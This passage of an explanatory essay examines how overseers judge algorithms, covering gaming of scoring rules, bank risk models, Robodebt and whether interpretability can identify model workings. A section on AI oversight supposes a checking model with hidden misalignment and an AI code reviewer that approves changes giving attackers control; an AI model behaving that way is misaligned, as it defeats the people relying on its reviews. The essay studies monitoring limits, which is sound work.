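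One of their examples is a college that stops reading application essays. To put numbers on it, suppose 100 advantaged and 100 disadvantaged applicants all have the same grades. Those with strong essays have a qualification of 10, and the others have 4. Sixty of the advantaged applicants and 30 of the disadvantaged applicants have strong essays. Without the essays, the college cannot tell applicants apart, so it fills its 90 places by lottery. The average qualification of the admitted students is 6.7, and half of the places go to the disadvantaged group.

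If the college first admits the 30 disadvantaged applicants with strong essays and then holds the lottery for the other 60 places among everyone else, the average qualification rises to 7.4 and the disadvantaged group gets about 61% of the places. The proof works by showing that every simple rule of this type has a cell that someone can split similarly.

But a college might not choose a better complex rule. If it read every essay and admitted the 90 strongest writers, the average qualification would be 10, but only a third of the places would go to the disadvantaged group. The improved lottery is fairer because it treats the two groups differently, which the law may forbid. The theorem therefore doesn't show that replacing a simple rule with the most accurate model makes decisions fairer. Someone has to choose the complex rule with fairness in mind, or audit it.

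Simplifying a model can also create an incentive to favour one group. When the college reads the essays, knowing an applicant's group adds no useful information. When it stops reading them, the average qualification is 7.6 in the advantaged group and 5.8 in the disadvantaged group, so a college that wants the best students has a reason to favour the advantaged group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that any simplification of this kind that ignores group membership creates such a reason where none existed before. A regulator that requires a simple decision tree should therefore check that the tree's users do not bring group membership back in through their own judgment.

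The theorems do not cover linear formulas, such as the five-variable credit model, because these formulas do not assign each person the average score of their cell. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave that case open. The credit-card data still fit the same pattern, since the audited complex model was both fairer and more accurate than the simple one.

### When nobody knows what the misalignment is

Blattner and colleagues mention that someone who designs an algorithm can use their approach to oversee it, by treating the algorithm as the party with different aims. An AI laboratory that uses one model to check another's work could do the same. In the 2021 version of the paper, the regulator doesn't know which lenders are misaligned, but it knows what a misaligned lender would want, such as more risky loans. The laboratory may not know whether the checking model is misaligned, or what it would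 want if it were.

In the theory, a regulator that is unsure about the disagreement but can assign probabilities to it should choose the explainer that leaves the smallest expected error. Suppose again that the regulator wants 3x₁ + 2x₂, but that the model may add k times one of ten other variables, each equally likely. The regulator can audit only one of the ten, so it has a 10% chance of picking the right one and the expected error is 0.9k². The simple model still leaves an error of 4, so auditing is better only if k is below about 2.1. Not knowing where the misalignment lies makes auditing less valuable, but this favours the simple model only if the misalignment could be large.

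The overseer can test a simple model to find out how much performance it gives up, but it cannot measure a disagreement that nobody has described. If the overseer's beliefs about possible misalignments leave out the true one, auditing will look safer than it is. The credit-card test is somewhat reassuring, since the general explainer removed most of the approval gap without anyone aiming it at ethnicity. But it did so because late payments are related to group membership. It would have missed a misalignment unrelated to the main drivers of the model's behaviour, as it missed x₃.

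For many AI tasks, such as reviewing computer code, a five-variable formula can't do the job, so the realistic alternative to a powerful AI model is often a smaller one that people understand somewhat better. The theory assumes that the regulator sees and controls everything in the simple model. This assumption is false for a small language model, which may have hidden misalignments of its own. The overseer therefore has to consider the errors caused by those misalignments as well as the errors caused by the model's weakness.

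The squared error in the theory is also an average, so it can hide rare but severe failures, as accuracy did for the lethal prescriptions. Suppose an AI reviewer examines a million changes to a company's software and approves three that would give an attacker control of the system. A regression on all its decisions would not reveal these three, so the overseer would have to search for the conditions that cause the reviewer to make such errors.

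## What happens when people and firms adapt to the model that judges them?

Borrowers often behave differently depending on which model the lender uses, but the credit-card test assumed they wouldn't. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites an Indonesian census that added a question about flat-screen televisions. The question led people to understate their ownership by 16% in a follow-up survey, to look poorer to officials who hand out aid.

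This is the Lucas critique on a small scale. A model fitted before anyone had a reason to hide a television will underestimate the wealth of people who hide one. Goodhart's law, named after an observation the economist Charles Goodhart made in 1975, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Some adaptation is welcome, as when a student raises a test score by studying, but it is a problem when it changes the score without changing what the score is meant to predict.

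Adaptation is a reason to choose structural models, because a model that includes people's motives can forecast how they will respond. But it is also a reason against simple published rules, because people can exploit a rule more easily when they know what it rewards.

### How gaming spoils a score

Suppose a lender scores people on one habit, such as how many calls they make. Let x be a person's natural level of the habit, and suppose that x is also the score the lender would ideally give. The rule adds β to the score for each unit of the habit. If changing the habit by s units costs a person ½cs², the person gains most by choosing

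s = β / c

Write g for 1/c, which measures how easily someone can game the rule. The person's score is then

α + β(x + βg)

If g is the same for everyone, everyone's score rises equally and the lender can correct for this by lowering the constant α. The harm comes from differences in g, because the lender can't tell a person with a high x from a skilled gamer. If x and g each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated, the average squared error, with the best choice of α, is

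(1 − β)² + β⁴

A standard method fitted to old records sets β at 1, which gives no error on those records but an error of 1 in use. A lender who anticipates the gaming sets β at about 0.59, which cuts the error in use to 0.29. This second rule looks worse on the old records, where its error is 0.17 instead of 0.

Many companies deal with gaming by retraining their models on recent data. In this example, the first retraining would lower β to 0.5. People would then game less, so the second would raise it to 0.8. The rule would eventually settle at 0.68, with an error of 0.32. Retraining would repair most of the damage, but it would take several rounds and never quite reach the best rule, because each round treats people's current behaviour as fixed.

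### Paying Kenyans to look rich

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested this reasoning on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Many Kenyans borrow from apps that set credit limits partly by how applicants use their phones. The researchers built a similar app, which recorded calls, texts and other phone use. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so they paid people according to characteristics the app predicted, such as income or intelligence.

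The researchers first recorded habits without rewarding any of them. Then they estimated how hard each habit was to change by offering randomly chosen people a randomly chosen reward for a single habit. One offer was 12 shillings, or about 12 US cents, for each incoming call that week. Texts were very easy to change. The estimates imply that a reward of 0.4 cents per text would lead a typical person to change the number they send by about 11 a week, while the same reward per call would change the number of calls they make by less than one. Incoming calls were harder still. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their habits as those at the 10th.

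The researchers used these estimates to build strategy-robust rules. They calculated how people would respond to each candidate rule and chose the one whose scores would be most accurate after that response. They compared these rules with ones from LASSO, a standard method that assumes people's habits stay the same. LASSO's rule for income deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, while the strategy-robust rule deducted 0.107 cents and used evening texts, which are harder to change, in place of incoming texts.

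In the last stage, some participants learned only that they could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. Others also saw the formula and an earnings calculator. The table shows the typical error in the weekly payment (root mean squared error), averaged over all characteristics.

| Condition | Standard rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Records from weeks without rewards | $3.66 | $3.74 |
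| In use, formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| In use, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |
| Researchers' forecast for a disclosed formula | $7.78 | $4.02 |

The strategy-robust rule performs about 2% worse than the standard rule in familiar conditions. Once people could see the formula, its error was 11% lower than the standard rule's. Disclosing the standard rule raised that rule's error by 23%, whereas switching to the strategy-robust rule at disclosure would raise a lender's error by only 9.3%. When the formula was secret, the difference between the two rules was small and uncertain. For income alone, the difference was not statistically significant even after disclosure.

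The structural model correctly forecast which rule would do better, and its estimate of the strategy-robust rule's error was close. But it greatly overestimated the harm from disclosing the standard rule. A regulator that relied on the forecast would have been much too pessimistic about whether lenders could safely publish their existing rules.

Both rules were linear and used at most three habits, so the strategy-robust rule's advantage did not come from being simpler. The researchers did not test a random forest or any other flexible predictor, so the experiment can't show whether complexity makes a model harder to game. It does show that keeping the formula secret makes gaming harder. Among people who saw the formula, 75% of the estimated changes in habits went in the direction it rewarded, compared with 39% among people who had to guess.

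Secrecy can fail suddenly. Björkegren and colleagues describe a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out a digital lender's lending rule over several months, then took $30,000 in a day and vanished. A lender could also limit gaming by showing its formula only to a regulator, but then applicants could not check their own scores.

An overseer who wants to publish a rule needs to know how easily people can change each input. Dropping the inputs that are easiest to change discards useful information, and it did worse in simulations by Björkegren and colleagues. A survey is an inexpensive way to estimate how easily people can change each input. When the researchers built rules from a survey about how Kenyans would respond to rewards, the rules achieved about 80% of the predicted improvement for income but none for intelligence.

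### Why the weakest cadets did worse

In the Kenyan experiment, the researchers knew how people might respond and could measure it in advance. Sometimes nobody thinks of the response that matters. *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence* (Fernández-Villaverde, 2020) applies the Lucas critique to machine learning but makes a partial exception for experimental data. The US Air Force Academy had experimental data, but a forecast based on them failed.

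The academy puts first-year students into squadrons of about 30, who live, eat and study together. For years it had assigned them at random, which let researchers measure how classmates affect one another. Carrell, Sacerdote and West (2013), in *From Natural Variation to Optimal Policy?*, found that students with low predicted grades did better when more of their squadron had high verbal scores on the SAT, the US college admissions test. An increase of 10 percentage points in the share of high scorers was associated with a gain of about 0.05 grade points for these students.

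The academy's leaders wanted fewer students on academic probation, so the researchers assigned half of each class entering in 2007 and 2008 to squadrons designed to help the weakest third. An algorithm placed weak students with many classmates who had high verbal scores. To make room, it moved most of the middling students into their own squadrons. The researchers assigned the other half of each class to squadrons at random for comparison.

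The researchers predicted that the weakest third of students would gain 0.053 grade points, but these students' grades fell by 0.061 relative to the comparison group. The middle third, who were not supposed to be affected, gained 0.082. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because only one of 1,000 simulations that assumed the original estimates were right produced a statistically significant loss for the weakest students.

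The students seem to have divided their squadrons themselves. About a quarter of them answered a later survey on whom they had studied with. Among weak students, the share of study partners who were also weak was 17 percentage points higher in the designed squadrons than in the random ones. About 12.5 points came from having more weak students around, and the remaining 4.6 from whom they chose. They also studied with high verbal scorers less often than if they had picked partners at random. The original estimates measured the effect of having able classmates in the squadron, but those classmates had helped only while weak students spent time with them.

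Carrell and colleagues could hardly have found this in the old data. The share of high verbal scorers in the designed squadrons was within the range that weak students had already experienced. Some random squadrons had also contained many strong and weak students and few in between, and weak students in them had done no worse. The researchers cannot rule out that the middling students mattered in some other way, perhaps by linking the two groups. They write that they know of no method that would have predicted the outcome.

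Nobody had a structural model of the academy, which would have needed to explain how students make friends. The comparison group was a better safeguard: half of each class stayed in randomly assigned squadrons, so the academy could see that the policy was doing harm. An overseer introducing a new model can do the same by keeping some cases under the old procedure and comparing the outcomes.

### Banks that estimate their own risk

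Banks have an even better opportunity to adapt, since some build the models that determine their own capital requirements. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets international standards for these requirements. Its 1988 agreement, Basel I, gave each broad type of loan a fixed risk weight. Basel II, agreed in 2004, let large banks use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default.

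A bank that estimates a lower probability of default needs less capital. For a mortgage on which the bank would lose 20% of the loan if the borrower defaulted, the Basel formula requires €3.13 of capital per €100 lent at a default probability of 2%, but only €2.00 at 1%. Estimating 1% when the true probability is 2% would cut the capital required for that loan by more than a third.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) found that German banks systematically underreported risk once they began using such models, especially banks with more to gain from doing so. An earlier version of the paper estimated that the models underpredicted default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Honest modelling errors could produce a gap of that size, but they would not explain why it was larger at banks with more to gain from underreporting.

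Behn and colleagues also found that loans made under the new approach defaulted more often and lost more money than other loans, despite having much lower risk weights. The banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier. Interest rates remained informative partly because capital requirements did not depend on them. A supervisor can look for measures that a firm needs for its own business and gains little by distorting.

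Models also disagreed with one another. In 2013 the Basel Committee reported that when 32 large banks assessed the same borrowers, differences between their models could move a capital ratio of 10% up or down by as much as 2 percentage points. In 2017 it restricted what banks could model. They may no longer use their own models for most shareholdings, or their own estimates of how much they would lose when a large company or another bank defaults. The Committee also set minimum default probabilities and introduced an output floor:

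risk-weighted assets = the larger of the models' figure and 72.5% of the standard figure

The floor limits the reward for understating risk, but it also weakens the capital penalty for taking more risk when a bank's models fall below it. A bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets under the standard weights has a floor of €72.5 billion. If its models give €90 billion, it can save capital by lowering its risk estimates until the models give €72.5 billion. If they give €60 billion, lowering the estimates further saves nothing, but the bank can lend to riskier borrowers with the same standard weight until its models reach €72.5 billion, without needing more capital.

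The EU began applying these rules in January 2025. Its floor is 55% in 2026 and rises to 72.5% in 2030, with concessions for some mortgages and companies until the end of 2032. The UK plans to start in January 2027 at 60% and also reach 72.5% in 2030. The United States is stricter. Under a 2010 law, a large bank's models can raise its minimum capital requirement but cannot lower it below the standard one. In 2023 US regulators proposed to stop using banks' own models for credit risk, but the industry objected strongly and the regulators turned to milder versions.

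### Would a simple rule do better?

Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England argued in a 2012 speech, *The Dog and the Frisbee*, that bank regulation had become too complicated to work. They compared about 100 large banks at the end of 2006, just before the financial crisis. The leverage ratio, a bank's capital divided by its total assets, helped distinguish the banks that later failed from those that survived, but the official risk-weighted ratio did not.

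The two ratios can rank banks in opposite orders. A bank with €4 of capital per €100 of assets has a leverage ratio of 4%. If its assets have an average risk weight of 30%, its risk-weighted ratio is 4/30, or 13.3%. A second bank with €6 of capital per €100 of assets and an average risk weight of 60% has a leverage ratio of 6% but a risk-weighted ratio of 10%. The risk-weighted ratio makes the first bank look safer, but that ranking is reliable only if the bank's low risk weights are right.

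David Aikman, Haldane's colleague Sujit Kapadia, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and others developed the argument in 2014. They found that short decision trees based on a few indicators predicted bank failures in the crisis about as well as regressions that used more information. Their simulations suggested that simple methods of setting capital can do better when data are scarce or extreme losses are fairly common. Both conditions hold for banking crises, which are severe and so rare that a complicated model has little relevant data to learn from.

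These tests cover only one crisis and about a hundred banks, but Goodhart's law raises a more serious objection. Few countries limited leverage before 2008, so most of the banks had little reason to manage their leverage ratio to satisfy regulators. The ratio might predict failure less well once regulators enforce it, since a bank that needs the same capital for every €100 of assets has a reason to choose riskier ones.

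Banks have exploited crude rules before. Basel I required the same capital for a loan to almost any company, however risky, and much less for some guarantees than for loans. Viral Acharya, Philipp Schnabl and Gustavo Suarez showed in 2013 that banks had taken advantage of this gap by moving assets into separate vehicles and guaranteeing the vehicles' investors against losses. When the assets fell in value, the banks bore most of the losses.

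The evidence on leverage limits is less alarming. Dong Beom Choi, Michael Holcomb and Donald Morgan studied large US banks after regulators tightened their leverage limit in 2014. The affected banks shifted towards riskier assets, as the objection predicts, but the researchers found no increase in overall risk, apparently because the banks also had more capital. A crude limit can therefore be worth having even if banks partly work around it.

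Regulators now use both kinds of rule, since Basel III added a minimum leverage ratio of 3% to the risk-weighted requirements. In 2021 Marcus Buckmann, Kapadia and colleagues tested such combinations on data from before the crisis. Together, a leverage ratio, a risk-weighted ratio and a measure of stable funding could identify most of the banks that later failed, with fewer false alarms than any of the three alone. Those data cannot show how banks would adapt to all three limits, but a combination should be harder to game. A bank that buys risky assets to make the most of its leverage limit will need more capital under the risk-weighted rule, unless its models understate the risk of those assets.

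## Do people catch more errors when they can see how a model works?

A readable model is easier to game, so an overseer who chooses one needs a benefit that offsets this risk. The usual hope is that someone will notice the model's mistakes. This happened in a well-known medical case, but in experiments, people who could see how a model worked were often no better at catching its errors.

### The asthma error

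The medical case is a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. One program the team tried produced readable rules. According to one rule, patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than those without.

In the project's records, asthmatic patients with pneumonia died less often than other patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. About 11% of all patients died. Suppose that 6% of asthmatic patients die in intensive care but 25% would die at home. A model trained on the records would predict the 6% and rank asthmatics among the safest patients, so a hospital that relied on it would send home some of the people most likely to die there. The hospital needs to know the risk without intensive care, which the records hardly cover.

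An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the error. The test cases followed the same pattern, so a model that treated asthma as protective would score better on them. A doctor who reads the rule can see immediately that something is wrong.

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a model of the same type as the explainable boosting machine, which learns a curve for each input. The model was readable and accurate, with an AUC of 0.857, against 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered it too, perhaps because these patients also got earlier or more intensive care. The original team also had readable models but had not recognised either problem. The curve for heart rate also looked odd, and the researchers found that the data contained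 no rates between 40 and 120, apparently because someone had recorded every normal rate as zero.

An expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. But the records do not show how much asthma should raise the risk, so the corrected model relies on medical judgement for that term.

### The apartment with three bathrooms

The pneumonia researchers studied whole models before any hospital used them, but most people who check a model's work see one case and one recommendation at a time. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a readable model helps with this kind of checking. The four experiments involved a total of 3,800 people recruited online.

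Participants guessed the sale prices of apartments in New York with a model's help. In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features of the apartment or eight. The version with two was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Everyone who had a model saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same rounded predictions, so any difference between these groups came from how the researchers presented the model. Another group had no model.

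The last two apartments were traps. One, which the researchers had invented, squeezed one bedroom and three bathrooms into 726 square feet. The formula gives

3 × $350,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

The formula's estimate is far too high, because a third bathroom adds little to a one-bedroom apartment. The other trap was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the formula priced at $1.19 million but which had sold for $649,000.

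People who saw the short formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it. But on the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who saw only the prediction. On the apartment with two bathrooms, the groups stayed about equally close to the model's price, although those who saw a formula made larger errors. People without a model did better there than people with one. On ordinary apartments the model helped, and people would have done even better if they had copied its predictions.

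A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people wrote down their own guesses for all the apartments before they saw the model, and those who then saw a formula did no worse than the others. The researchers suspected that the formula's numbers had distracted earlier participants from the odd layout. They tested this on another 800 people, half of whom saw a message pointing out the unusual number of bathrooms. Among those who didn't get the message, people who saw the formula again corrected the model less. People who got the message corrected the model more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

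The researchers themselves used the formula to find the model's weakness, and designed the traps after noticing how much it would overvalue extra bathrooms. The pneumonia team also found its error by studying the model instead of individual predictions. The experiments are therefore evidence against showing a formula to people who handle cases one by one, but not against having specialists read it beforehand. They also tested laypeople on a single task, and an estate agent might have noticed the bathrooms anyway. An overseer can try to catch errors without a readable model by asking staff to record their own judgement first or having software flag unusual cases.

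### Do explanations help people reject bad advice?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. Adding explanations made no significant difference.

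The results depended heavily on whether the person or the system was more accurate alone. In one experiment, people judged correctly whether hotel reviews were fake 55% of the time, an AI system 73%, and people with the system's help 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the system again 73%, and the two together 90%. People who are good at a task may also be better at judging when to overrule the system. Requiring a person to approve every AI decision can therefore lower accuracy if the system is better than the person. However, the pooled figures measure average performance, and a person could still be worth having for rare, severe errors that don't show up in an average.

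To test whether explanations help people catch errors, researchers have to separate correct advice from incorrect advice. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, in which 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced. A language model, GPT-5.1, gave them a verdict on each car, and the researchers chose the cars so that 75% of its verdicts were right. Some participants also saw a written explanation. Independently of this, some saw two more verdicts, one based only on the photographs and one only on the car's specifications.

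| What participants saw | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Overall verdict and two separate verdicts | 74.7% | 35.8% |

Explanations made people's decisions more accurate, but only because people accepted more advice and most of the advice was right. Explanations did not help people reject wrong advice, and the small fall shown in the table could be due to chance. The separate verdicts made people significantly worse at rejecting wrong advice.

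Showing people the separate verdicts leads them to accept about 3.7 more correct verdicts and about 1.5 more wrong ones per 100 cars. This does more harm than good if accepting a wrong verdict is more than about 2.4 times as harmful as rejecting a correct one. An overseer who screens for lethal prescriptions would probably put the ratio far higher.

Seeing the two separate verdicts made people more likely to follow the overall verdict when the two agreed, but did not change their decisions when the two disagreed. The researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not indicate accuracy, and participants could not have known this. In many real systems agreement does indicate accuracy, so it would be sensible to trust the overall verdict more when the two agree.

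Other recent experiments found similar results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared several types of explanation and found no difference in how often people followed wrong advice. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read an AI model's written reasoning, which sometimes contained errors. Their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the answer, and missing steps were the hardest errors to notice. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues had 280 people forecast bicycle rentals and showed some of them the curves inside a readable model. The curves had no significant effect on whether people chose to use the model. But of the 68 participants who beat the model, 67 had access to its predictions, so people can sometimes improve on a model's output.

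Wrong AI advice can mislead experts too. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* tested people reading X-rays who received an AI verdict and a heatmap, which highlights the parts of the image that influenced the verdict. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced ones, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The first ten suggestions were always right, which may have encouraged the radiologists to trust the rest. Hospital staff would have the same experience with any system that is usually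 right.

### Would another sample give the same reading?

A reviewer who reads a model before anyone uses it faces a different problem, because the model's apparent reasons may depend on which cases happened to be in the training data. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, drew 100 random training sets from each of several public datasets and fitted many kinds of model to them, to check whether the same inputs ranked as most important each time.

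One measure compares two ranked lists. Suppose one training set gives age, blood pressure and asthma as the top three inputs, and another gives age, asthma and heart rate. The lists share their first input, half of their top two and two-thirds of their top three, for an average of 0.72. On one genetic dataset, the best method scored above 0.9 and all the others scored below 0.3.

The rankings were generally much less stable than the predictions, and more accurate models did not have more stable rankings. Simple models were not reliably more stable than complex ones either. This fits the Rashomon effect, in which many models are almost equally good, so a small change in the data can decide which one comes out best.

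A readable model's formula accurately describes that model even if the model is unstable, so a regulator who approves a fixed formula knows exactly what it does. But if the owner refits the model every month, last month's review may no longer apply. A reviewer should also be cautious about treating a pattern in one model as a fact about patients or borrowers. The asthma pattern was more trustworthy evidence about the records because it appeared in the results of the rule program, logistic regression and the 2015 model.

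### Robodebt

Governments sometimes keep using a simple, stable and easily checked rule for years after people have found its fault. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, sought to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. It compared a person's yearly income in tax records with the income they had reported to the welfare agency each fortnight. If the two did not match and the person did not supply other evidence, such as old payslips, the scheme assumed that the yearly income was spread evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from that.

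The law based payments on what people actually earned in each fortnight, so the calculation was wrong for many people with irregular work. Take a simplified benefit of $500 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman has no work for 13 fortnights and correctly receives $500 each time. She then finds a job, stops claiming, and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. Her income for the year is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. At that income she would have been entitled to

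$500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50

The scheme therefore concludes that she received $450 too much in each of the 13 fortnights and demands $5,850. She owes nothing.

Before Robodebt, officials generally treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate, for instance by asking the employer for records. Under the scheme, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves. In 2021 a Federal Court judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

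A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that the law did not allow this use of averaging, and that the proposal sent to the cabinet omitted this advice. It also found that in 2017 officials had misled an inquiry by the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government. That year a tribunal member ruled in several cases that averaging could not establish a debt. The government carried on with the scheme and did not appeal the rulings, though an appeal would have put the question before a court. It did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, as it was conceding a case in the Federal Court.

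The rule's simplicity helped people detect the error. Lawyers could compare one line of arithmetic with the law, and a recipient who had kept her payslips could show that her own debt was false. It would have been harder to say what was unlawful about an opaque model. But the people who found the fault could not stop the scheme themselves, and those with the power to do so ignored or concealed the warnings. An independent auditor with the power to suspend the scheme could also have found the fault without a readable rule, by checking a few hundred random debts against payslips. This check would have worked just as well if a neural network had calculated the debts.

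## Can the workings of a large AI model be identified?

Checking a random sample of decisions, which could have exposed Robodebt, reveals little about cases unlike those in the sample. An overseer who wants to know how a large AI model will behave in new conditions therefore has a reason to examine its internal workings. The overseer then faces the economists' question of whether the evidence supports one account of how the model works or many.

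The overseer has one advantage over an economist, who cannot observe a market's demand curve directly. The developer of a neural network has all of its weights, the numbers that determine its output for every input, and anyone with the weights can run the model to see what it does in a particular case. But training on the same data may produce different models, and more than one short description may fit the same weights equally well.

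### Equal scores, different models

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it could produce many models that do about equally well on held-back data from the same source as the training data. This is close to the Rashomon effect. It warns that such models can behave very differently in new conditions, and that something as arbitrary as the random numbers used to start training can determine which one the developer gets.

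Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at a daily rate of

β − 1/D

where β measures how fast an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Suppose the growth rate is 0.2. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 fits this, and so does a β of 1.2 with a D of 1. In the standard model of an epidemic, the largest share of the population infected at one time is

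1 − (1 + ln R) / R, where R = β × D

This is 30% for the first pair and 1.5% for the second. Both pairs fit the early data perfectly, so a program that fits the model to those data will return whichever pair its search happens to reach.

Neural networks have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random starting numbers. Their accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a model's score on the ordinary photographs did not predict its score on the pixelated ones. They also tested ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease, which performed similarly on images from the types of camera used in training but varied more on images from a new type.

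This differs from the asthma error, which any model that fitted the pneumonia records well would have learned. With underspecification, training may be able to produce a good model, but an ordinary accuracy test cannot pick it out. The hospital would have to test the candidates on images from the new camera. It could also ask the vendor to retrain the model several times and report how much the copies disagree. With a large language model, this would be affordable only for the last and cheapest stages of training.

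### Many explanations of one network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the steps by which a trained network computes its answers. A typical explanation consists of a circuit, which is a small part of the network that reproduces some behaviour by itself, and an interpretation of what each piece computes. Researchers test explanations by removing or altering pieces and checking whether the output changes as expected.

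Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation can pass such tests. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or it could check for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first".

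The researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for each. Both algorithms passed the causal test perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the neurons.

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Preferring the simplest circuit did not narrow the explanations to one. Networks that had to learn several tasks at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Large language models also learn many tasks, so these results may not apply directly to them.

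Some evidence suggests that the problem exists in language models too. A common test asks a model to complete a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", where the answer is Anna. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found two circuits that both did this task perfectly but overlapped by only 4.1%.

### Would two auditors report the same thing?

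The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested whether circuits could supply reliable evidence for this, using the same sentence-completion task and GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. An analyst looking for a circuit has to choose, among other things, how to disable parts of the model and how to score the result. Mahale took the options from published work and tried 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement for an overseer about which layers were most involved and how widely the circuit was spread.

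The table shows how often two analysts who picked their settings at random would file different statements.

| What the analysts have agreed beforehand | Chance that their statements differ |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% |
| How to score the result | 59% |
| The circuit's size, which the statement then leaves out | 27% |

The most common statement, from 41% of the settings, was that the behaviour came mainly from the early layers. The second most common, from 28%, was that it came from the late layers.

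The 73% figure probably overstates the problem for a careful auditor. A third of the circuits had only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, and the smallest circuits chose the right name about half the time, no better than guessing. An auditor could reject those as explanations. Using only circuits with 5,000 or more connections would not help, though. They all led to the same statement, but so did random sets of connections of that size, because sets that large touch every part of the model. Among circuits with 500 to 2,000 connections, statements still differed in 43% to 57% of pairs.

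Circuits that look different might also do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports structurally distinct circuits that carried out the same computation. Mahale therefore checked whether the GPT-2 circuits succeeded and failed on the same sentences. The circuits agreed on 60% of the sentences, hardly more than expected by chance given each circuit's accuracy, so they were not interchangeable. Mahale's study covers a single task in one small model, and nobody knows whether larger models would do better or worse.

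### Does one group of neurons control an answer?

Researchers often make a narrower claim, that a certain group of neurons controls a certain answer. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, examined such claims in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer Scar, a model first has to identify the main character as Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from when the model only had to name the main character. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as Simba. Replacing 12 random neurons never had this effect.

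Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons, depending on the case. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This happened more often when the model was less sure of its original answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for "less sure" after seeing some of the data.

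These subsets are compatible explanations, unlike two rival algorithms for XOR. If two fuses are wired in series, removing either one puts out the light, so the light depends on both. It would be a mistake to remove one fuse and conclude that the light depends only on that one.

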